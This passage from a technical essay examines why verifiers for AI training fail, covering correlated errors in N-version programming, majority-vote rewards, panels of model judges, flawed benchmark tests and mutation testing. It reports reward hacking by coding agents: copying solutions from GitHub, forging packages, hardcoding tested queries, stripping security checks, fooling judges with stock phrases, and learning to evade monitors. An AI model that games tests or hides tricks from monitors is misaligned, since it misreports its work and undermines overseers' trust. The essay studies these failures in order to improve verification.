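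$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j).$$

If the versions failed independently at the observed rates, more than one would fail on about 127 inputs in a million, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, about 100 standard deviations more. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

They found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one version. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when arithmetic has limited precision.

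Shared teaching does not explain the common faults well, because every one examined so far appeared at both universities. The specification is also an unlikely cause, since Knight and Leveson had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Professional programmers might do better than students, though the student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several faults with others.

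Knight and Leveson concluded that voting can be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. They also concluded that their figures might not apply to other programs.

### Why separate authors fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programmers who work separately can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Suppose a large number of programmers could have written the program. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them whose version would fail on input $x$, so $\theta(x)$ measures how difficult the input is. The average of $\theta(x)$ over the inputs the program will receive is $p$, the failure rate of a typical version.

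If we pick two programmers at random, both versions fail on a given input $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb E[\theta(x)^2]=p^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta(x)).$$

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be $p^2$, where $p$ is the average probability that one program fails. The actual probability is higher by the variance, across inputs, in the chance that a program fails. This variance is zero only if essentially every input is equally difficult, which is rarely true of a real task. Keeping the programmers apart makes their choices independent, but they still face the same difficult inputs.

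For example, suppose that every version has a 50% chance of failing on the same tenth of inputs and never fails on the rest. A typical version then fails on 5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.25% of inputs, but they actually fail together on a quarter of that tenth, or 2.5%. The difference, 2.25 percentage points, is the variance in failure probability across inputs.

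A majority vote among three versions does not help here if the wrong answers agree. On a difficult input, the chance that at least two of the three fail is one half, the same as for one version. The vote is therefore wrong on 5% of all inputs, compared with about 0.7% if the versions failed independently. The table also gives results for difficult inputs on which a smaller or larger share of versions fail.

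| Share of versions that fail on the difficult tenth | One version | Vote of three | Vote of nine | Vote of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 1.0% |

If more than half of the versions fail on the difficult inputs, adding versions makes the shared mistake more likely to win the vote. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting helps on average if each input causes fewer than half of the versions to fail. Even then, it can help much less than it would if versions failed independently. In one of their examples, no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail, and a typical version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. Reducing the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

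We can see from the same numbers why comparison is better at finding faults than at confirming that answers are correct. In the 50% case, two versions disagree on 5% of inputs on average. If a pair disagrees that often, a tester who tries 100 random inputs has a better than 99% chance of seeing a disagreement. But if wrong answers match, half of the answers the two versions agree on for difficult inputs are wrong, and a tester who trusts agreement will accept them.

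### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran these programs on a million random inputs. On 429 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

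Most of the shared failures came from one geometric calculation. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right circle to check is the smallest one that contains all three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

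Changing the programming language did not remove the mistake. Among pairs of programs written in different languages, 146 had failures in both programs, and in 81 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. Much of the improvement comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures.

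About 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs. The other groups averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting had removed nearly all the mistakes peculiar to one program and left the shared ones. This is still a worthwhile gain for a running system, but the remaining mistakes are more of a concern in a reward because they are consistent, so a policy can learn to repeat them.

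### Majority vote as the reward

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question many times. The most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 12.9 to 40.2. As with MATH-500, the model may have seen these problems in earlier training.

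At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers often differ from one another, so when the label is wrong, most wrong attempts still fail to match it and correctly receive no reward.

The share of correct rewards can be misleading, though. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a problem whose answer is 15. Four attempts answer 12, two answer 15, and the other 14 all give different wrong answers. The label is 12, so the four attempts that gave it earn a reward and the two correct ones do not. The other 14 rightly earn nothing, so 70% of the rewards are correct. But the false-accept rate is 4 out of 18 and the false-reject rate is 100%, so $J$ is about −0.22 and training on this problem pushes the model away from the right answer.

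The Eckhardt and Lee model fits this situation closely. The attempts are independent draws from the same policy, and $\theta(x)$ is the policy's error rate on question $x$. More attempts give a more reliable estimate of the policy's most common answer, but that answer may still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of the problems in MATH-500 and 73% of those in AIME 2024.

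Average accuracy can rise even as a model loses the ability to solve some problems. For example, a model might solve problem A in 40% of its attempts, with its wrong answers scattered, and problem B in 30%, with the same wrong answer in another 50%. Its average accuracy is 35%. Majority-vote training pushes it towards always solving A and never solving B, which would raise the average to 50%. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

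Training on agreement makes agreement weaker evidence of correctness, as it did for the model that learned to match its answers to two wordings of a question. Once the policy gives only one answer to each problem, $\theta(x)$ is always 0 or 1, its variance is at the maximum for that average error rate, and two attempts both fail as often as a single attempt does. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a milder version of this effect, in which debugging can make separate versions more reliable but also less diverse.

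Gupta and Joshi cite work by He and colleagues on rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, without outside checks. On full-size sets of problems, every such reward eventually led to collapse, within roughly 1,000 training steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, the share of correct attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. A model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, so neither the reward nor the level of agreement reveals the problem.

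Trusted answers to a few problems can help if the trainers choose the problems well. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked problems at random.

### Panels of model judges

Some teams ask a panel of models to judge each output and take the majority verdict, because different models might make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the label that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

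Kohli recorded each judge's errors and calculated how strongly they were correlated between judges. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}.$$

A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. In the main dataset, the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges had about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would have only about 2.6.

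The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items in that dataset. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A team would need trusted answers to know which judge was best. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

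All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they also chose the same wrong label. Some of these may be disputes rather than mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed. But the number of effective votes was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

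More accurate judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one response in each pair as better.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
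| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six of those frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six frontier and five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing frontier models from different companies did not make their errors more independent. Adding the weaker models to the six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes, but the panel with the fewest effective votes was still the most accurate. The number of effective votes indicates how much to discount the panel's agreement, but as Hossain and colleagues point out, it does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

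On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 68%. As in the bottom row of the earlier table, voting can reduce accuracy when most of the judges fail on the same items.

These experiments used fixed sets of outputs, but a policy in training can search for outputs that most of the panel wrongly accepts, and a trick that works on one model often works on others. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" 81% of the time on average, compared with 67% for Qwen2.5-72B and 15% for GPT-4o. If those rates apply to the same set of outputs, Llama and Qwen must both wrongly accept the same output at least 47% of the time, and their two votes would be a majority on a panel of the three.

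A stricter rule could require every judge to accept an output, just as the Swedish railway turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. Because GPT-4o would have to accept too, false accepts in this example could not exceed 15%. The rule would also reject more correct outputs, but false rejects usually do less harm in training than false accepts that the policy can exploit. The rule would not catch a mistake that all the judges share. Gupta and Joshi found no reinforcement learning tests of methods that combine judges and account for their correlated errors, so the effect on a trained policy is still uncertain.

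### Tests and code from the same model

When a model writes both a program and its tests, the expected outputs in the tests act as a pseudo-oracle. If the model misinterprets the task, the same mistake can appear in both. For example, if it writes the program on the assumption that the relevant circle always passes through all three points, it will probably use that circle to work out the expected outputs too, and the incorrect program will pass.

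Running the tests can still expose a slip in the code, such as a wrong variable name, because the model is unlikely to repeat the slip when it works out the expected output. This makes the tests useful for debugging, but they are much weaker evidence that the program does what the user asked for.

Using a different model to write the tests may help only a little. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 65% of pairs of failing programs failed on exactly the same inputs when the same agent software wrote both programs, compared with 55% when the agents were different. The difference was somewhat larger for the judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues. When two copies of one model were trained with different random seeds, their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Neither study measured tests written for a program, so these figures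 are only a rough guide.

Using a different algorithm can remove some shared mistakes. For the prime counter, one program might test every number for divisors while a faster one crosses out multiples. HARDTESTGEN applies this principle by using slow brute-force solutions as oracles. But changing the algorithm does not correct a misreading of the task. If a model reads "below the limit" as "up to and including the limit" when it writes both programs, both will print 8 instead of 7 for a limit of 19, because 19 is prime.

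### Comparing with a trusted reference

If there is good reason to trust one of the programs, comparing the others with it can reveal mistakes they share. Knight and Leveson checked their 27 versions against the gold program instead of taking a vote among them, so they could detect a failure even when eight versions had the same fault.

Anthropic's 2026 project to build a C compiler with AI agents used GCC as its reference in this way. Csmith exposed bugs in GCC too, but GCC has had decades of use and repair. If a program with only one correct behaviour runs differently when compiled with a new compiler than with GCC, the bug is more likely to be in the new compiler.

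For most programming tasks, several behaviours are acceptable, so a difference from the reference solution does not prove an error. PatchDiff applies differential testing to patches written by coding agents, comparing each patch's behaviour with the reference solution's. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used this method to examine the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The agent's developers had selected every patch in that data because it passed its tests.

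For each task, a language model wrote a script that called the changed code on six to twelve inputs and marked which of these the task description covered. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference solution, discarded any input whose results differed between the two runs, and then ran it on the agent's patch. Of 873 patches, 530 (61%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. Only 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the task description covered.

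A language model then classified 60 of those 169 patches as wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. One of the wrong patches added a special case for the exact path that the test checked. Another removed security checks from a login system. Many of the harmless differences were in the order or format of the output. In 15 harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the task description more closely than the reference did.

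The 6.9% is uncertain because no human reviewed the cases. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 patches judged wrong but also judged 32 others wrong. Counting every patch that either model judged wrong raises the share to 10.5%. Even so, a reward that required identical behaviour on every input would have rejected 530 patches, most of them apparently for differences the task description did not rule out.

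How often valid solutions differ depends partly on where the reference comes from. In the first dataset, someone had inserted a bug into working code, and the reference reversed that change. In a second dataset, R2E-Gym, the references were real changes by software developers, often adding features that could reasonably work in several ways. In R2E-Gym, 59% of patches differed from the reference only on inputs that the task description did not cover, compared with 41% in the first dataset.

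Testers can reduce such false alarms by making the comparison less strict. Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers, so small rounding differences would not count as failures. This did not remove every ambiguity. In the rerun by Ron and colleagues, some Gemini programs measured an angle from the other side, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results in very close cases. These results counted as failures because they differed from the reference, although the specification arguably allowed both methods.

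A trainer who rewards only exact matches therefore teaches the policy to copy the reference's incidental choices as well as its correct behaviour. If the reference has a bug, the policy can earn the reward by reproducing the bug, as the terminal agent did when it copied a faulty program for comparing version numbers.

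## Regression oracles and how they go out of date

A regression oracle uses the accepted behaviour of an earlier version of the program as its trusted reference. The tester runs that version once, saves the results and compares them with the results of later versions. This requires no specification and no second team of programmers.

The simplest regression oracle is a file of stored outputs. A snapshot test stores something larger, such as the full text of a web page, and the testing tool usually lets a developer accept a changed page as the new snapshot with one command. Tools such as Randoop and EvoSuite also generate the inputs. They run the current code on those inputs and write the results into assertions, so a program can have thousands of tests without anyone deciding what it should do.

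Regression oracles work best when people want a program's behaviour to stay the same. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, 18 of which ask an agent to make a library faster without changing its output. In 16 of these, the new output must match the old bit for bit. In 13 other tasks, the agent moves an old application to newer versions of the software it runs on, and the verifier replays recordings of how the original application behaved.

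### Old bugs and intended changes

The prime counter counts the primes below a limit, so it should print 7 for a limit of 19. Suppose a tester stores that output and the output for a limit of eight billion, which is wrong because the limit wraps around. The test for eight billion passes until a programmer fixes the bug, and then it fails because the correct count doesn't match the stored one.

Now suppose a new version prints 8 for a limit of 19. The programmer may have made an off-by-one mistake, in which case the test should fail. Or the owners may have decided that the limit itself should count, in which case the program is correct and the stored output is out of date. The test compares the same two outputs in both cases, so only someone who knows what the owners want can tell which has happened.

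Zeng and colleagues therefore adjust their recordings wherever a task documents a change. Other tasks in their benchmark also include such deliberate changes. Version 5.3 of the programming language Lua added an integer type that alters some numeric results, and one release of the database engine turso fixed a defect in earlier releases. A correct program would fail if it were tested against outputs recorded before either change.

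### How often tests fail for the wrong reason

In "Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice" (2017), Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes studied 61 projects that ran their tests automatically after each change. About 18% of the runs failed. Flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code, caused 13% of the failures. Of the rest, 74% exposed a bug in the program and 26% came from broken or obsolete tests, so more than a third of all failures were not evidence of a bug.

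Updating an obsolete test often takes more work than replacing one expected value. In "Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution" (2012), Pinto, Sinha and Orso followed the test suites of six programs through many versions. Developers repaired some tests, but mostly they added, deleted and reorganised them. When they modified a test, the change tended to be complex and hard to automate.

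Flaky tests are common even in well-run projects. John Micco reported in 2016 that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. In "An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests" (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues examined how open-source developers had fixed such tests. The most common cause, at 45%, was failing to wait properly for another operation to finish. Other tests depended on the timing of parallel threads or the order in which the tests ran.

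A small amount of flakiness matters more when a reward requires every test to pass. If a correct program faces 50 tests and each independently fails by chance 1% of the time, the program passes all of them only about 61% of the time, a false-reject rate of about 39%. Because these errors are random, they should mostly slow learning down. Rerunning failed tests would help, but it would also give a program with a real intermittent bug more chances to pass.

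### Changes in intent, environment and behaviour

A correct test can become wrong when the software's owners change what they want, and somebody then has to replace the expected output. A learned verifier can go out of date in the same way if the rules it learned change.

The environment can also change while the program and its test stay the same. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out at a command line. They repaired 28 tasks, 12 of which had problems caused by changes to outside resources such as software packages, public web services or web pages. The remedy is to remove the dependency or pin its version. A maintainer can detect the problem by rerunning the reference solution. If it used to pass and now fails, its environment has probably changed. This check was more dependable than asking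 inexpensive language models to find such tasks, because the models often disagreed.

Finally, the thing being tested can change in response to testing. In *Software Testing Techniques*, Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox. Just as a pesticide leaves behind the insects it cannot kill, every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that it cannot find. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and its tests expose 90. After programmers fix those 90, the same tests find none of the remaining ten. The detection rate has fallen from 90% to zero, although the tests have not changed and the program is much better.

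Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse because training can increase the number of undetected errors, as it did with the planted triggers. In Beizer's case, the hidden bugs become a larger share of those that remain, but there are still only ten. Trainers who stop writing new tests may not only miss errors but also teach the policy to produce more of them.

### How old tests become rewards

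Many coding tasks for AI agents come from changes that human developers have already made. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer submits a change as a pull request, which usually contains both new code and new tests. To turn it into a task, benchmark builders restore the project to its state just before the change. They give the agent the original description of the problem, called an issue, and hide the tests.

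OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built this way from 12 Python projects. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the developers' change and pass after it. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after, and check that the agent has not broken anything else. If $F$ and $P$ are the two groups, an agent's patch gets the score

$$r=\prod_{t\in F\cup P}\mathbf 1[t\text{ passes}],$$

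so one failed test reduces it to zero.

The PASS_TO_PASS tests are an ordinary regression oracle. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests also resemble one, because developers normally add such tests to protect their own solution from later changes. The benchmark, however, uses them to judge other people's solutions. In one task, the reported issue is that a function ignores an argument called `copy`. The hidden test requires a warning, with specific wording, that the argument will be removed. The developers settled on that wording in a discussion the agent cannot see, so an agent that made the argument work instead would fail.

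OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. They flagged 38.3% for a vague description and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One serious objection out of three was enough to exclude a task. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some good ones. The 500 tasks OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified.

Training sets use the same method on a larger scale. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) offers 32,079 tasks from 3,617 projects in 20 programming languages. A pipeline filtered the tasks without manual checks.

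### What the audits found

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a second review. It covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and 59.4% turned out to have serious flaws:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of the developers' own solution. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A valid solution that uses another name fails before any test can run.
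- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the issue did not ask for. One pull request had fixed three problems in a mathematics library, but the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI chose these tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 82 tasks had flawed tests, which is 16.4% of the 500. When GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the benchmark in 2024, those tasks could account for at most a quarter of its failures. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and they could account for most of the remaining failures. The tests were equally narrow in both years, but their flaws mattered more once models could solve nearly all the other tasks.

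The second problem was contamination, meaning the models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and for some tasks each could reproduce the developers' fix or distinctive details of the task description. Contamination can also hide a bad test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A better programmer without that memory could fail. A reward based on this test would therefore favour recalling the project's history over solving the stated problem.

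OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents led a review of suspicious tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review judged 27.4% of the public tasks broken. Engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks put the figure at 34.1%.

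The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Audits that start from failed attempts are likely to miss weak tests, because nobody has a reason to investigate a pass.

### Repairing the benchmarks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and removed 89. Together these make up 66% of the benchmark, about twice the share OpenAI estimated was broken. Part of the difference comes from 228 repairs that dealt only with the grading setup or a missing fact about the environment. For example, some scripts ran a project's entire test suite when they needed only a few tests.

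When an instruction and a hidden test disagreed, Dan and colleagues changed the instruction and kept the test. In one task, an agent had to report the names of installed applications. Two agents reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample", and the instruction did not mention dropping the ending. After Dan and colleagues added that requirement to the instruction, all five systems whose runs the paper compares solved the task. Before accepting a repair, they had an engineer who had not seen the original task solve the repaired one using only the new instruction. If the test was at fault, they nearly always removed the task.

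This makes the grading fairer, but it changes the stated intent to fit the test, so the developers' incidental choices become official requirements. That does little harm in a benchmark, which only needs to grade everyone by the same rules, and probably little in training, as long as the choices are reasonable.

The work took 23 contracted engineers a total of 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final automated audits had flagged. The average over all 731 tasks was 33 minutes per task. At that rate, checking the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would take about 17,700 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one engineer.

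Training teams therefore rely on automatic filters. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) had a model agent check whether each task's instruction was clear and matched the tests. Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. Training on the filtered set improved results on two benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

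Repairs can change scores a lot without changing the ranking much. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after repairing it, and released the repaired version as 2.1. Scores moved by up to 12 percentage points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had often solved these five correctly, but the old tests had rejected their solutions.

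Most of this work corrected false rejects. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks with weak tests but wrote almost no new ones, and weak tests remain. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the V2 tasks and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

### Does every fixed reward stop working?

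The Qwen Team argue from problems like these that no fixed reward function can stay effective as policies improve, so the verifier has to evolve with the policy. Their paper also covers rubrics and user feedback, but its clearest figures come from coding tasks with hidden tests.

The team had already removed later commits from each project's history and turned off network access for tasks that did not need it. The policy, a version of Qwen-Turbo, still found shortcuts. In 4.3% of its training runs it looked for a copy of the solution, and 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% overall. The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each run and penalises suspicious steps, such as opening the original pull request. At intervals during training, a model agent reviewed recent runs for new shortcuts and added any recurring ones to the monitor's list.

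In the table, a hacked solution passes the tests but triggers the monitor, and a clean one passes without triggering it.

| Benchmark | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% | 0.70% | 36.49% | 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% | 0.84% | 50.73% | 66.33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.61% | 0.13% | 33.43% | 50.27% |
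| Average | 28.57% | 0.56% | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so judging by the tests alone, the monitor made the policy worse. Without the monitor, clean solutions became much rarer late in training, while the pass rate could stay high.

These results are good evidence for monitoring, but weaker evidence that the monitor has to keep changing. The experiment compares an updated monitor with no monitor, and a monitor with a fixed list might have done nearly as well. The same monitor supplied both the penalties and the final measurements, so a trick it never learned to detect would count as clean. A policy that looks up a solution counts as hacked even if it could have written the solution itself, so the unmonitored policy may be more capable than it looks.

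The theoretical arguments do not settle the matter either. The Qwen Team call reward hacking inevitable and cite a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, but that theorem does not show that training will reach a policy that exploits the proxy. The Qwen Team also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves as specified. This limit applies equally to weak and strong policies, so it cannot explain why a verifier would get worse as a policy improves.

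*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It tested 15 language models as judges of one another's solutions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. A false-accept rate of 83% limits $J$ to at most 0.17, which leaves very little signal for training.

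None of these models had trained against the judge, so this is closer to Beizer's paradox than to reward hacking. Weak models make errors that are easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models make fewer of these, and their remaining errors tend to follow consistently from one early mistake. The judge doesn't necessarily accept more wrong solutions in total from a stronger model, because that model produces fewer of them. If the weaker model were wrong on 60% of problems and the stronger on 20%, the judge would wrongly accept 19% of all the weaker model's solutions and 17% of all the stronger one's.

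An answer key would not be misled by persuasive reasoning, because it checks only the final answer. Gupta and Joshi treat it as an open hypothesis that verifiers with a reference also decay as policies improve. Several fixed verifiers have held up so far:

- The exact arithmetic checker that Egashira and colleagues used is right about every possible answer, so a stronger policy has no errors to find.
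- The MBPP tests that Zhang studied had plenty of gaps, but the policies did not exploit them more as training went on.
- Rajan told an agent to spend up to an hour per task trying to fool the graders of a scientific benchmark, which check outputs such as fitted parameters. It failed on all 61 tasks that finished. This was an attack by one model and not a training run, so it is weaker evidence than the other two.

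Proof checkers are another candidate, though they certify only the formal statement they receive.

A reward can also stop being useful while every verdict is still correct. Once a policy solves every task, GRPO provides no training signal. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, so training on those tasks would improve it little. The remedy is to use harder tasks, which doesn't require changing the verifier.

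The claim is more convincing for tests with gaps that a stronger model could find. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that weaknesses that did not matter when a benchmark was new may become exploitable as agents improve. Rajan measured this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by asking two models for patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, counting any passing patch that behaved differently from the reference solution. If we count only differences on inputs the issue describes, the figures are 8.2% and 21.8%. Both models had seen part of the reference solution, and without it Sonnet 5.5's success rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%. A policy in training does not see the reference solution and is not told to cheat, but it makes far more attempts.

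### What it costs to update a verifier

Some updates take little work and last. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. The benchmark now blocks all network access except the connection to the model, which stops this kind of copying without a list of suspicious websites. Some agents then forged packages they could no longer download. The forgeries worked in the agent's own workspace but failed once the researchers graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project.

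Fixing the tests is harder to automate. In Rajan's experiments, 62% of the repair tests that a language model wrote failed on the reference solution. In one trial, a model acting as judge reported that new tests had closed the loopholes in seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed this for only one. Rajan got much better results by keeping only tests that passed on the reference solution and failed on the wrong patch, which produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set. Such a test could still reject other correct solutions, since it was checked against only one.

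A stronger verifier also takes computing time. Gupta and Joshi report that a small model that rechecks only the answers a rule has rejected added 6% to the time for each training step, and a fuller combination of rules and a model added 25.7% to training time. A monitor for coding agents has to read much longer records.

Changing the verifier during training makes progress harder to follow, because a jump in reward may come from the policy or from the new verifier. The repairs to Terminal-Bench changed some scores by 12 points with no change in the agents. If a team has kept its old rollouts, it can separate the two effects by scoring a sample of them with the new verifier.

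The policy can adapt again after each update. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained judges on the phrases that had fooled them. Mean false accepts during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had previously collapsed did so again. But a new search found phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. A rare comparison of fixed and updated verifiers used a model's confidence in its own answers as the reward. Policies exploited a frozen scorer after about 100 steps. A scorer that changed with the policy lasted the full 150 steps, although scorers of this type also collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

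Penalising whatever a monitor detects is also risky because a policy can avoid the penalty by hiding a trick instead of giving it up. Rajan cites two studies in which policies learned to evade monitors during reinforcement learning. Readers cannot tell from the Qwen Team's 0.56% whether the policy hid its tricks or gave them up, unless a reviewer who played no part in the training also checked the clean solutions.

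## Testing the verifier

It would be better to find a verifier's gaps before training starts than to repair them after a policy has learned to exploit them. Since the 1970s, software engineers have looked for gaps in their tests with mutation testing, in which they plant small faults in a program and count how many the tests detect.

Testers call each faulty copy of the program a mutant. A tool makes mutants by applying mutation operators, simple edits such as replacing one comparison with another, changing a constant or deleting a statement. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant.

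Suppose the prime counter has only one test, which checks that it prints 8 for the primes below 20. One mutant counts primes up to and including the limit. It survives because 20 is not prime, so it also prints 8. From this mutant, a tester can see that the program needs a test with a prime limit. For 19, the correct program prints 7 and the mutant prints 8.

Some mutants survive because they contain no fault. In a function that returns the larger of two numbers, replacing > with ≥ matters only when the numbers are equal, and then either one is the right answer. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so it should not count against the tests. If a tool makes $M$ mutants, $E$ of them are equivalent and the tests kill $K$, then

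$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{K}{M-E}.$$

No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, but *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes that this has not been the main obstacle for companies that use mutation testing.

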